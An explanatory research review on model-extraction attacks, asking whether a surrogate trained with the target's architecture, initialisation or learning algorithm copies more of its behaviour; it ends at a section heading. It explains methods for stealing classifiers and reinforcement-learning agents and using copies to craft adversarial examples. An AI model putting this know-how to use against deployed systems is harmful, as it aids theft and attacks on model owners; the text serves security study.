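# Does a surrogate model trained with the same learning algorithm as its target copy more of its behaviour?

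## What is copied, and what counts as the same learning algorithm?

Model extraction is an attack in which someone copies a machine-learning model that they can use but not inspect. Usually, a company keeps the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) on its own servers and sells access through an interface that takes an input and returns an output. An attacker gathers inputs, perhaps fifty thousand photographs, submits each one as a query, records the answers, and trains a second model on the photographs and their answers. Researchers call the model under attack the target (or the victim, or the oracle) and the copy the surrogate (or the substitute).

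An attacker training a surrogate has to choose the kind of model, its starting weights and the training procedure, as the target's owner did earlier. The evidence is mixed on whether making the same choices as the owner produces a closer copy, partly because researchers have meant different things by "a close copy" and "the same algorithm". If it does, an attacker who knows how the target was trained can copy more of its behaviour.

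How much an attacker can learn from a target depends on what the target returns. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) lists the possible outputs of a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into classes: the label of the most likely class, that label with a confidence score, the scores of the top few classes, the scores of all classes, or the raw numbers (logits) behind the scores. A game-playing agent returns actions, and a language model returns text. More detailed answers help the attacker. *Attackers Can Do Better* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2025) reviewed 44 papers on copying image classifiers, and every one that compared labels with probabilities got a better surrogate from probabilities. A fair test of the learning algorithm's effect must therefore give every surrogate the same type of answer.

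Attackers can target many kinds of model. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions reinforcement-learning agents (programs that learn by trial and reward), image generators and vision-language models. But research is unevenly spread across the kinds of model. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues, 2025) found 97 papers on stealing a model's behaviour, and 47 of them attacked image classifiers.

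*In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) gives two broad reasons for extracting a model, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants a working product without the cost of building one or paying for each query. The method is distillation, which developers also use legitimately, where a student model learns from a teacher's outputs. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and three other companies of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models over millions of requests.

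An attacker doing reconnaissance wants to study the surrogate in order to attack the target. They might search the surrogate for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a model misclassifies them, or use it to work out whether a particular record was in the target's training data. A surrogate that corrects the target's errors is a worse copy for these purposes, although it suits a thief very well.

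### Measuring a copy

Behaviour is the most that queries can pin down. In a network of ReLU units, a very common kind, one can double all the weights feeding into a unit (and its bias), halve the weights leading out of it, and leave every output unchanged. Many sets of weights therefore compute the same function, and no number of queries will tell them apart. Jagielski and colleagues accordingly define success by outputs. Write T for the target, S for the surrogate, x for an input and y for the correct answer to it. An attacker may then aim at any of these:

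accuracy = Pr[S(x) = y], over inputs and correct answers from the task

fidelity = Pr[S(x) = T(x)], over inputs from some chosen distribution

functional equivalence: S(x) = T(x) for every possible x

*I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, points out that an attacker can estimate fidelity by querying the target, because measuring it requires the target's answers, not the correct ones. Where the target is wrong, a surrogate cannot be both right and faithful. Jagielski and Papernot illustrate this with a target that uses a straight line to separate crosses from dots and puts four points on the wrong side. A slightly different line that misplaces the same four points has perfect fidelity on the data, while a line that places all the points correctly has higher accuracy but lower fidelity.

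Functional equivalence is a much stricter standard than high fidelity on a test set. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some small networks are impractical to recover exactly. Where each input feature can take 256 values, a two-layer network twelve units wide can give a non-zero output on no more than one input in about 4.3 billion. A surrogate that always returned zero would pass almost any test against such a network without being equivalent to it. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no splits, are easier to recover. The attack in *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) recovers random forests (groups of trees whose predictions are combined) exactly, with a fidelity of 1.0 both on test data and on inputs sampled uniformly from the forest's whole input space. Ordinary test data may never reach some branches of a tree, so *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks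 that exploit model explanations, prefers uniform sampling for any claim to have recovered the whole function.

A single fidelity figure also mixes two quite different achievements. Agreeing with the target where it is right may only mean that both models learned the task. Agreeing where it is wrong is harder to explain without copying. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues separate the two with the help of joint accuracy, the share of inputs on which target and surrogate are both right:

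agreement on the target's correct answers = joint accuracy / target accuracy

agreement on the target's mistakes = (fidelity − joint accuracy) / (1 − target accuracy)

One target model was 91.76% accurate. A surrogate agreed with it on 90.61% of inputs (fidelity), and both models were correct on 87.02% (joint accuracy). The surrogate therefore reproduced 94.8% of the target's correct answers and 43.6% of its mistakes.

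### Agreement without copying

Suppose two people who have never heard of each other each train a model to sort images into ten classes. Each model is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent and fall evenly on the nine wrong classes. Both models are right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of images. Both are wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, and in one case out of nine they then pick the same wrong class, which adds 0.11%. The two models agree on about 81.1% of images, and neither has learned anything from the other. For accuracies a and b and K classes, the general rule is

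chance agreement = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (K − 1)

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a version of this to correct agreement scores. They subtract chance agreement from observed agreement and divide by 1 minus chance agreement, so that independent models score 0 and identical ones 1. Cohen's kappa, a much older statistic that *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) also covers, instead estimates chance agreement only from how often each model predicts each class. With ten equally common classes, that estimate is 10%, and the two unrelated models above would score 0.79. The split measure is less misleading, because the second model would agree with the first on only 1.1% of the first model's mistakes.

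That 1.1% assumes that models make errors independently. Real models' errors are correlated, so shared mistakes are weaker evidence of copying than that figure suggests. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 classifiers for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the pair chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had guessed randomly among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42.3% and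 12.7%.

Kim and colleagues also found that, on the larger leaderboard, models with the same architecture agreed on errors about 7.6 points more, after controlling for accuracy and other traits. This is a correlation across public models, and models with the same architecture may also share starting weights or data. Still, anyone testing whether a matched surrogate copies better could mistake this kind of resemblance for copying, because two models with the same recipe may resemble each other more even if neither learned from the other's answers.

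The remedy is an independent baseline, a model trained for the same task without the target's answers. Jagielski and colleagues supply one in an attack on an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. Their surrogate, a large network trained on the target's answers for the whole ImageNet training set, scored 96.24% for fidelity, or agreement with the target, measured over each model's five most likely classes. The same network scored 95.11% when they trained it on ImageNet's own labels, so using the target's answers added 1.13 points.

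Testing the effect of the recipe requires such a baseline for each recipe. Suppose a matched surrogate reaches 92% fidelity and a mismatched one 90%, while independent models trained with the matched and mismatched recipes reach 89% and 86%. The matched surrogate is the closer copy, but the target's answers added three points to its fidelity and four to the mismatched surrogate's. An attacker who only wants a close copy can ignore where the agreement came from, but the claim that a matched surrogate learns more from the target's answers depends on it.

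### The parts of a training recipe

"Same learning algorithm" can mean a match on any of several things.

| Part of the recipe | What it settles | Two possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Model class | The general kind of function | A decision tree, or a neural network |
| Architecture | The layout within that class | An image network with 18 layers, or one with 34 |
| Initialisation or base model | The weights before training starts | Random numbers, or weights from earlier training on other data |
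| Objective | The quantity that training pushes up or down | Error in predicting labels, or reward in a game |
| Optimiser and settings | How training adjusts the weights | Large steps or small ones, and the order of the examples |
| Data | What the model learns from | The target's own training images, or other images |

Strictly, the learning algorithm is the objective, the optimiser and the optimiser's settings. Model class and architecture determine the hypothesis class, which is the set of functions the learner could produce. An attacker can match everything in the table, but usually not the data, because a surrogate learns from the target's answers and the target learned from other data.

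Few studies vary these parts one at a time. Jagielski and colleagues put architecture, training procedure and training data under one heading, "deployment knowledge". In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues trained surrogates with three architectures. The smallest, SimpleNet, always started from random weights, while the larger ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 always started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs. Any gap between SimpleNet and ResNet surrogates therefore combines the effects of architecture and pretraining. The same experiments include a ResNet-34 target trained from scratch and a pretrained ResNet-34 surrogate, a pair that counts as having the "same architecture" although their starting weights differ.

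Readers often cannot tell which parts of the target's training the researchers matched. Of the 47 papers on image classifiers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed in *I Stolenly Swear*, only seven stated whether the target started from pretrained weights, and 29 did not give the surrogate's starting weights.

In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the exact details of the training set-up, and varied only whether the surrogate's random starting weights and random order of training examples matched the target's. The task was Fashion-MNIST, small pictures of clothing in ten classes, on which models of this kind are about 90% accurate. Fidelity on test images was 93.4% with neither source of randomness matched and 93.7% with both matched. Jagielski and Papernot name nondeterminism in the graphics processors as one reason why even a full match does not produce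 an identical model.

The match hardly affected fidelity on test images, but raised it from 67.1% to 73.6% on adversarial examples and from 60.2% to 65.7% on random noise. Matching only the starting weights, or only the order of examples, did not raise fidelity on any of the three kinds of input. A study that matched only one of these, or measured fidelity only on test images, would have found almost no effect.

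### What it means to leak more

A target might leak more to a matched surrogate in the sense of *query efficiency*, meaning that the surrogate copies it more closely for a given number of queries. This is often what matters in practice, because a service may charge for each query and may notice an unusual number of them. *SoK* recommends plotting fidelity against the number of queries and comparing how many queries each attack needs to reach the same fidelity. A single point on such a curve can mislead, because a small surrogate may copy the target more closely than a larger one after a thousand queries, when there is little to learn from, but less closely after fifty thousand, when the larger one can use the extra answers.

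A higher *ceiling* is a different advantage. It means that the matched copy ends up closer to the target however many queries the attacker makes. For example, a surrogate that can only draw straight boundaries will never reproduce a target with curved ones. If the attacker's model class contains the target, an exact copy is possible, though training may not find it. A matched recipe can also need fewer queries without raising the ceiling, if a mismatched surrogate gets equally close with more queries.

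Finally, the surrogate may pick up *unrequested traits*, behaviour that the attacker's queries did not cover. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* raises the concern that a student trained on harmless coding answers may gain skills that are also useful for cyberattacks, without the safeguards around the original model. Measuring fidelity on inputs like the attacker's queries cannot show whether such traits pass more easily between models with the same starting weights, because the traits by definition appear on other inputs.

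## Why would the same algorithm give a closer copy?

Using the target's learning algorithm could give a closer copy for two reasons. First, a different kind of model may be unable to represent the target's function, however many queries the attacker makes. Second, when many functions fit the answers the attacker has collected, a surrogate trained the same way as the target may arrive at one similar to the target's. Both effects are easy to show in models small enough to work out by hand, but harder to find in large neural networks, where a surrogate often disagrees with its target even on the surrogate's own training inputs.

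### When the surrogate cannot express the target

Take a target that receives two numbers, x and y, each between 0 and 1. It returns 1 if both exceed 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so on a plot of all possible inputs it returns 1 in the top-right quarter of a square. Suppose the attacker's surrogate is a linear classifier, which draws a single straight line and returns 1 on one side of it. The best line runs at 45 degrees, along x + y = 4/3. It cuts off the inner corner of the quarter, a triangle with an area of 1/18, and takes in two slivers outside the quarter with an area of 1/72 each. Target and surrogate therefore disagree on

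1/18 + 1/72 + 1/72 = 1/12

of the square, or about 8.3% of inputs. An attacker with a few dozen queries may do worse than this, and one with a billion cannot do better. A decision tree that asks two questions (does x exceed 0.5, and does y?) can copy the target perfectly.

To avoid the ceiling, the attacker needs a model class that contains the target's function or a very close approximation of it, but this doesn't have to be the target's own class. If the roles are swapped and the target is the diagonal line, a tree can approximate it with a staircase of small steps if its depth isn't limited. A large enough neural network can approximate the square corner as closely as the attacker likes. It may need more queries than a tree, though, because it has to learn from examples that the boundary runs parallel to the axes, whereas a tree's boundaries always do. With flexible surrogates, model class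 may therefore affect the number of queries needed more than it affects the ceiling.

*From Counterfactuals to Trees* tested this on decision trees and random forests. Besides its own exact attack, the paper tested two older ones, in which the attacker trains an ordinary surrogate on the target's labels and on counterfactual explanations. A counterfactual explanation is a similar input that would have received a different answer, such as the same loan application with a higher income. The paper tried three surrogates for each target: a small neural network with two hidden layers of 20 units, a tree or forest with the software's default settings, and a tree or forest with the target's exact settings. It measured fidelity mainly on 3,000 inputs spread evenly over the input space and averaged the results over five runs.

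The neural network always did worse than the trees and forests, which the researchers attribute to the shape of the boundaries. The target's exact settings gave no advantage over the defaults and sometimes slowed the surrogate's progress towards high fidelity. The researchers attribute the slowdown to constraints such as a maximum depth. That is plausible, because later splits can correct a poor split near the top of a tree, but only if the maximum depth leaves room for them. On one dataset, forests with default settings reached 98% to 100% fidelity after 3,000 queries, so the exact settings could have added very little.

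This is good evidence that model class matters when the target is a tree, but weaker evidence that it matters in general, because the only alternative was one small network with mostly default settings. A larger or better-tuned network might have narrowed the gap.

### Choosing among functions that fit

Even a surrogate that can express the target's function may not find it, because a limited number of answers usually fits many functions. The simplest case is a linear model that multiplies two input numbers by two weights and adds the results:

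f(x) = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the owner trained the target on a single example, with input (1, 1) and correct answer 2. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example perfectly, including (1, 1), (2, 0) and (−5, 7). The pair the owner gets depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks, repeatedly moves the weights a little in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Here, each step changes both weights by the same amount, so gradient descent from (0, 0) ends at (1, 1).

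An attacker now submits the query (2, 2), and the target returns 4. Again, any two weights that add up to 2 will fit. The table shows the weights three attackers might arrive at.

| How the attacker trains the surrogate | Final weights | Answer to (3, 3) | Answer to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0), like the owner | (1, 1) | 6 | 1 |
| One weight at a time, from (0, 0) | (2, 0) | 6 | 2 |
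| Gradient descent from (0.5, −0.5) | (1.5, 0.5) | 6 | 1.5 |

The target's answers are 6 and 1. All three surrogates give the same answer as the target when the two input numbers are equal, but only the matched surrogate does so when they differ. Starting from zero is not better in itself. If the owner had started from (0.5, −0.5), the target's weights would be (1.5, 0.5), and the third attacker would have the perfect copy.

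Suppose each attacker makes a second query, (1, 0), and receives the answer 1. Only the weights (1, 1) fit both answers, so all three surrogates become exact copies. The matched attacker's advantage therefore shrinks with more queries and disappears once the answers determine the function.

The choice of query also matters. An attacker who queried only (1, 0) would get the wrong weights, (1, 0), whether they used the owner's procedure or adjusted one weight at a time. The matched attacker succeeded with (2, 2) because that query points in the same direction as the owner's training example.

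Phuong and Lampert (2019), in *Towards Understanding Knowledge Distillation*, proved a general version for linear classifiers with d weights, where the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. If gradient descent starts from zero and takes very small steps, the student's final weights are the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the queries. This projection is the part of the teacher's weights that can be formed by combining queries. With d random queries, the span includes every direction, so the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly.

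*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) extends the result to other starting points. Write t for the target's weights, s for the surrogate's starting weights and P for projection onto the span of the queries. Then

final surrogate weights = s + P(t − s)

and the error that remains is the part of t − s that lies outside the span. In the example, the third attacker started at s = (0.5, −0.5), so t − s = (0.5, 1.5). The query exposed the part of this along the diagonal, (1, 1), and left an error of (−0.5, 0.5).

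When gradient descent trains a linear model, the changes it makes to the weights lie in the span of the training data. If the target started from the same weights as the surrogate, t − s therefore lies in the span of the target's training data, and by the formula, queries that cover this span leave no error. Suppose inputs have 1,000 features, but every training example is a combination of 50 basic patterns. An attacker whose surrogate starts from the target's starting weights could recover the target exactly from 50 independent queries that combine the same patterns, while an attacker with different starting weights might need 1,000.

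With 50 queries, however, the second attacker would do just as well on ordinary inputs, because the remaining error affects only inputs that the 50 patterns cannot produce. In this linear setting, sharing the target's starting weights helps only on inputs unlike the queries.

There are also reasons to expect less benefit from matching the algorithm. Neither result depends on how the teacher got its weights, so an attacker with enough queries can copy a linear target whatever algorithm produced it. Phuong and Lampert also studied deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices together. These can express the same functions as a plain linear model, but gradient descent follows a different path when training them. If such a student starts with small enough weights and meets some technical conditions, it still ends up arbitrarily close to the same projection. Two architectures can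 therefore train differently and reach nearly the same solution.

Exact recovery also requires the target's output probabilities. A label alone shows only which side of the decision boundary an input is on, so any finite number of labels is consistent with a range of weights.

### From linear models to wide networks

Neural networks are not linear, but very wide ones come close to being linear in their weights. Each weight moves so little during training that one can approximate the result by

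output after training ≈ output before training + (change in weights)·(gradient at the starting weights)

The gradient lists how much the output changes with each weight, and it takes the place of the input in the linear example. The *neural tangent kernel* measures how similar two inputs are by comparing their gradients. Since the gradients depend on the architecture and the starting weights, changing either can change how a network generalises from its queries to other inputs.

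Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MER-Inspector*, use this approximation to bound the fidelity gap, which is the share of inputs on which target and surrogate disagree. For N queries and K classes, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ m(γ) + 4KC√tr(Θ) / (γN) + 3√(log(2M₀/δ) / (2N))

Here m(γ) is the share of queries on which the surrogate does not score the target's answer higher than the alternatives by more than a chosen margin γ. Θ is the matrix of kernel values between queries, and tr(Θ) is the sum of its diagonal. C measures how much training changed the target's outputs, weighted by the inverse of Θ. The last term accounts for sampling variation, and M₀ is a constant that depends on γ, N, K and the largest kernel value. As in the linear case, the surrogate's change in weights is a projection of the target's.

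Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with a matched recipe, who knows the architecture, the starting weights and all the training inputs, sees full probabilities, and can make unlimited queries. They give no bound for a mismatched attacker. Even with one, comparing the two bounds would not show which attacker gets closer, because an upper bound can be far above the actual gap between copy and target. Theorists have proved related results about agents that imitate other agents and about student models that share a teacher's starting weights.

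Zhang and colleagues also use C as a practical measure of how easy a target is to copy. They describe it as the distance between the target's change in weights and the projection of that change, but their formula gives the squared length of the projection. A low C therefore means that the target's weights changed little in the directions the queries expose, not that the queries expose most of the change, as their description would imply.

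In experiments on 16 architectures, C correctly predicted which of two targets was easier to copy in 88.89% of pairs from the same family of architectures, but in only 55.38% of pairs from different families, little better than guessing. The attacker always matched the target's architecture and settings, so these tests show which targets are easier to copy, but not whether matching helps. The approximation also fits ordinary networks imperfectly, because it treats the kernel as fixed during training, when in practice the kernel changes considerably early on. The researchers therefore computed the kernel after training.

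### What high fidelity leaves open

In the small linear example, surrogates that matched the target on one kind of input differed on another. Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, looked for a similar effect in neural networks that are already good copies. They gave every surrogate the same type of architecture as its target, using one-layer networks for census data, ResNet-50 for medical images and the language model BERT for financial news. They extracted one surrogate per dataset with each of two attacks, then created thousands of variants of each surrogate by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units.

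On a set of chest X-rays, the variants' fidelity to the target stayed at about 96%, but their answers on individual X-rays varied. Baltz and colleagues use *ambiguity* to mean the share of X-rays on which at least one variant disagreed with the original surrogate. With one of the attacks and 5,000 variants, the ambiguity was 30% at the lowest rate of switching off and 72% at the highest.

Ambiguity rises with the number of variants, so a high value can sound more alarming than it is. If 5,000 variants each changed their answers on a random 0.1% of inputs, more than 99% of inputs would get a changed answer from at least one variant. *Discrepancy*, the largest share of inputs on which any single variant disagrees with the original surrogate, is more informative. It stayed below 4.35% on the X-rays but was 8% to 10% on census data about income, even when few units were off. On the income and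 employment data, variants also differed in how much more often they gave a positive answer for White people than for Black people, so someone who used a surrogate to check the target for discrimination could reach the wrong conclusion.

High fidelity and a matched architecture therefore do not determine individual predictions, and matching the rest of the training recipe might help to do so. But these variants were made by randomly damaging one surrogate, not by training it in different ways, so they are no evidence that sharing the target's starting weights or optimiser would select the variant closest to the target. Baltz and colleagues expect mismatched architectures to produce an even wider spread, but they did not test this.

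### Randomness and failed fits

In an early experiment on Fashion-MNIST, Jagielski and colleagues tried to measure what the rest of the training procedure contributes. A surrogate copied the target more closely only when it shared both the target's random starting weights and its random order of training examples. The table gives the fidelity for each combination, from ten runs of each.

| What the surrogate shared with the target | Test images | Adversarial examples | Random noise |
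|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and order of examples | 93.7% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Order of examples only | 93.2% | 65.4% | 60.2% |
| Starting weights only | 93.1% | 65.3% | 59.0% |
| Neither | 93.4% | 67.1% | 60.2% |

The linear analysis predicts part of this pattern. Any surrogate that fits the answers should do about equally well on test images, because they resemble the training images. A full match helped on adversarial examples and noise, which are further from the training data. But the analysis also predicts a gain from sharing the starting weights alone, and there was none. One possible reason is that a deep network can reach many separate solutions, and the order of examples helps determine which one it approaches.

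Jagielski and colleagues treated the remaining disagreement as a limit on all attacks that train a surrogate. In their view, even an attacker with the target's exact training set could not exceed about 93.4% agreement with the target on test images. Zhang and colleagues mention one remaining obstacle for such an attacker. The owner trains on the correct labels, but an attacker who sees only the target's answers does not have them.

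Later work on distillation found a more basic problem. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) trained students with exactly the same architecture as their teachers. For a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the student agreed with its teacher on more than 99% of test inputs when given enough images, as one would expect if many queries determine the function.

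It did not work for larger networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. A ResNet-20 student agreed with its ResNet-20 teacher on only 78.95% of the *training* images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83.3% after 5,000 passes. Changing the optimiser from stochastic gradient descent to Adam made the agreement worse. The student could represent the teacher's function, since the teacher's own weights would have given perfect agreement, but training did not find it. The argument from inductive bias assumes that a surrogate learns one of several functions that fit the target's answers, but these students did not fit their teachers' answers even on the training images.

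Stanton and colleagues then varied the student's starting weights. Starting from the teacher's *initial* weights made no difference, with 77.1% agreement on test images compared with 77.2% from random weights. They also tried mixtures of random weights and the teacher's *final* weights. A mixture with 25% of the final weights still led to a poor copy, while one with 37.5% led to nearly 100% agreement, because the student began close enough to the teacher's solution to converge to it. This is of little direct use to an attacker, because it requires the final weights of the model they are trying to copy.

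Sharing the target's training data doesn't necessarily help either. In another experiment, Stanton and colleagues trained teachers (small groups of networks) on half of CIFAR-100. Students trained on the other half copied their teachers more faithfully than students trained on the teachers' half, but were less accurate.

*A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks* (Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis, 2025) suggests a likely reason. It compared students that had the teacher's architecture and starting weights with independent baselines that also had both but learned only from the correct labels. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the baselines disagreed with a ResNet-50 teacher on 15.3% of test images. The students that relied most on the teacher disagreed with it on 15.1%, so the teacher's answers had contributed almost nothing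 to their agreement with it.

That teacher was 99.98% accurate on its own training images, so its answers there were nearly the same as the correct labels. The researchers then trained another teacher on randomly distorted images, which lowered training accuracy to 84%. This time the students disagreed with their teacher 13.6% of the time, compared with 19.6% for the baselines. Most of the extra agreement was on the teacher's mistakes, where the students' agreement rate was about 12 points higher.

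The first teacher was right on 60.5% of test images and the baselines on about as many, so if their errors had been independent, the baselines would have agreed with the teacher on about 37% of images. They agreed on 84.7%, without any copying. Shared starting weights may explain some of this agreement, but the models also shared an architecture and training data, and there was no baseline with different starting weights. An attack's 85% fidelity in this setting would therefore not be evidence of how much the target had leaked.

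Attackers cannot start from the target's final weights, but they can try to estimate them. In *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that an existing attack reached only 94.25% fidelity on small photographs, even with the target's architecture, initial weights, training data and optimiser settings. They then developed a method that uses some queries to estimate the target's trained weights in the lower layers and starts the surrogate from those estimates.

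How much this helped depended on the attack. Against a Fashion-MNIST classifier, it raised fidelity from 58.63% to 76.42% for an attack that generates its own query images, but only from 78.07% to 78.84% for one that uses real images. The estimates were rough. For a news classifier, they were only about 1% closer to the true weights than random numbers were, yet one attack's fidelity rose from 34.83% to 85.62%. Since the method also rescales the starting weights, some of these gains may come from the rescaling rather than from resembling the target.

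Xiao and colleagues often gained more fidelity by departing from the target's architecture. With surrogates five times as wide as the target, the same two attacks on Fashion-MNIST reached 92.66% and 84.50% fidelity. Extra size alone does not explain the gain. In one attack on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a surrogate three times as wide as the target reached 97.83%, while a deeper network that took up more memory reached 82.80% and a group of three ordinary copies reached 92.15%. A wider network can still express the target's function, and theory suggests that its extra units make it easier for training to find units that match the target's.

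Xiao and colleagues also tried surrogates whose architecture differed from the target's. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-24 copied a ResNet-18 target slightly better than another ResNet-18 did in all three attacks. On Fashion-MNIST, a different convolutional network did 2.5 to 17 points worse than a surrogate with the target's own design. But when they widened the mismatched surrogates, these did better than the ordinary matched ones in all six comparisons.

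## Does it help against reinforcement-learning agents?

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2020) made the most direct claim that an attacker needs the target's learning algorithm, in *Stealing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Fun and Profit*. They argued that an attacker should first work out which algorithm trained an agent and then train the copy with the same one. Their copies reached the target's score more often when the algorithms matched. But they compared matched and mismatched copies only by score, on one small game, and not by how closely the copies followed the target's actions.

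The game was Cart-Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. At each step the agent receives four numbers (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and rotation speed) and chooses a direction to push. It earns a point for every step until the pole falls, up to 200 points.

### How agents learn to act

An agent's *policy* gives the probability π(s, a) that it takes action a in state s. Training algorithms differ in how they search for a policy with a high expected total reward.

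A *value-based* algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. The agent then takes the action with the highest estimate. If the estimates are 40 for left and 35 for right, the agent always pushes left. DQN (deep Q-network) is the best-known example.

An *actor-critic* algorithm trains an actor, which outputs a probability for each action, such as 70% left and 30% right, and a critic, which estimates how good the actor's choices are. The critic's estimates guide the changes to the actor. PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR are all actor-critic algorithms.

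### Imitating an agent

In Chen and colleagues' study, the attacker runs the target in its normal environment and records the states and actions. The attacker doesn't see the probabilities the target assigns to actions, and knows nothing about its network or training.

The simplest way to use such recordings is *behavioural cloning*, which treats each state as an input and the target's action as its label, as in an attack on a classifier. But an agent's actions affect which states it reaches next, so a small error can take the copy to a state that the target never visited. The recordings don't show what the target would do there, so the copy's next error is likely to be larger.

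Chen and colleagues instead used *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), which trains two networks against each other. The generator is the copy, a policy that plays the game. The discriminator receives a state and an action and estimates the probability D(s, a) that they came from the target and not from the copy. In the original version of GAIL, the copy's reward for an action is

reward = −log(1 − D(s, a))

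An action with a 90% estimate earns a reward of 2.3, and one with a 10% estimate earns 0.1. A reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the copy to earn more reward, the discriminator trains on the copy's new behaviour, and the process repeats.

The attacker has to choose a reinforcement-learning algorithm for the generator, and Chen and colleagues try to use the same one as the target. They identify the target's algorithm with a classifier trained on the action sequences of other agents. Even when the algorithms match, much of the training differs, because the target learned from the game's score, while the copy learns from the discriminator's estimates, and the two start from different weights.

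### From the theorem to the training algorithm

Chen and colleagues justify the match with a theorem. Their attack succeeds if the copy's expected total reward is within δ of the target's and the expected distance between their action distributions is at most ξ. Suppose the attacker has an imitation method that brings this distance down to ε, and let t be the expected number of actions on which copy and target differ. The attack then succeeds if

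F = F*

maximum reward from t actions < δ

ε ≤ ξ

Here F is the hypothesis class that the extraction attack searches, and F* is the one that the imitation method searches. (Chen and colleagues print the last inequality the other way round, but their proof needs this direction. Their experiments set ε and ξ equal, so the slip does no harm.)

The part about action distributions follows almost directly from the definitions, since any method that imitates the target closely enough also counts as extracting it. The part about reward is weaker than it looks, because the proof compares the two policies' actions on the same sequence of states. If each action earns at most one point and the copy differs from the target on 3 actions out of 200, the proof bounds the gap in reward at 3 points. In an actual game, one wrong push might drop the pole at step 20, and the copy would lose the remaining 180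 points.

Chen and colleagues then infer that the attacker should use the target's training algorithm. This doesn't follow, because a hypothesis class is a set of functions, and different algorithms can search the same set. Neither class in the theorem depends on how the owner trained the target. In their experiments, PPO, A2C, ACER and ACKTR all train networks with two hidden layers of 64 units by default, so an attacker who uses PPO against an ACER target searches networks of the same shape as the target's.

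The theorem's conditions are also sufficient for a successful attack but not necessary. An attacker could search a larger class of policies that contains the target's. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that networks wider than the target copied classifiers better than networks of the same width did.

The one real difference in the behaviour these agents can learn is that a DQN agent always takes the same action in the same state, while PPO and ACER agents can vary theirs. If a PPO target pushes left 70% of the time in some state, a DQN copy can match at most 70% of its actions there. This could limit a DQN copy of a PPO target, but it doesn't explain why a PPO copy would fail against an ACER target.

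### The Cart-Pole results

Chen and colleagues trained copies of PPO and DQN targets with PPO and DQN generators, and repeated this 30 times. The table shows these results alongside those from their separate test of how similarly the models acted.

| Model compared with the target | Reward | Similarity of actions |
|---|---|---|
| Copy from the same family | Often reached the target's | For PPO, divergence below 0.05 on 97% of states |
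| Copy from a different family | Rarely reached the target's (PPO and DQN); never did (PPO copy of an ACER target) | Not measured |
| Same family, trained from scratch | Not compared | Often very different |

The best evidence for a matching effect is that the reward result held for both PPO and DQN targets. If one generator were simply better at imitation, it should have done better on both. However, DQN's default network had one hidden layer and PPO's had two, so agents with the same algorithm also shared an architecture.

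The ACER result avoids that problem, but Chen and colleagues show only a PPO copy failing to reach the ACER target's reward. They don't show an ACER copy of the same target for comparison, so perhaps ACER targets are harder to imitate with any generator.

The mismatched copies' failure at Cart-Pole is also odd, since PPO and DQN can both learn the game without a target to imitate. GAIL even helps them, because its reward is never negative, so a copy can earn more by keeping the pole up longer, whether or not it acts like the target. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, found signs of this in other tasks where a better agent lasts longer. Unless they corrected for episode length, the original GAIL reward did much better than the alternatives, and they attribute much of this advantage to the reward's bias towards longer episodes rather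 than to imitation. A high Cart-Pole score is therefore weak evidence of copying, and a low one may only mean that training went wrong.

GAIL training often goes wrong. In *A Pragmatic Look at Deep Imitation Learning*, Arulkumaran and Lillrank (2021) tuned and compared a range of imitation methods. They found GAIL hard to apply because adversarial training is unstable, and recommended non-adversarial methods. Even Chen and colleagues' matched PPO copy missed the target's reward on its first training cycle and reached it on the second. Their attack restarts until a copy scores as well as the target, so with a mismatched algorithm the attacker might need more attempts but could still succeed. If a matched attempt worked 30% of the time and a mismatched one 10%, six matched attempts or twenty mismatched ones would each give about an 88% chance of at least one good copy.

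### What the similarity test shows

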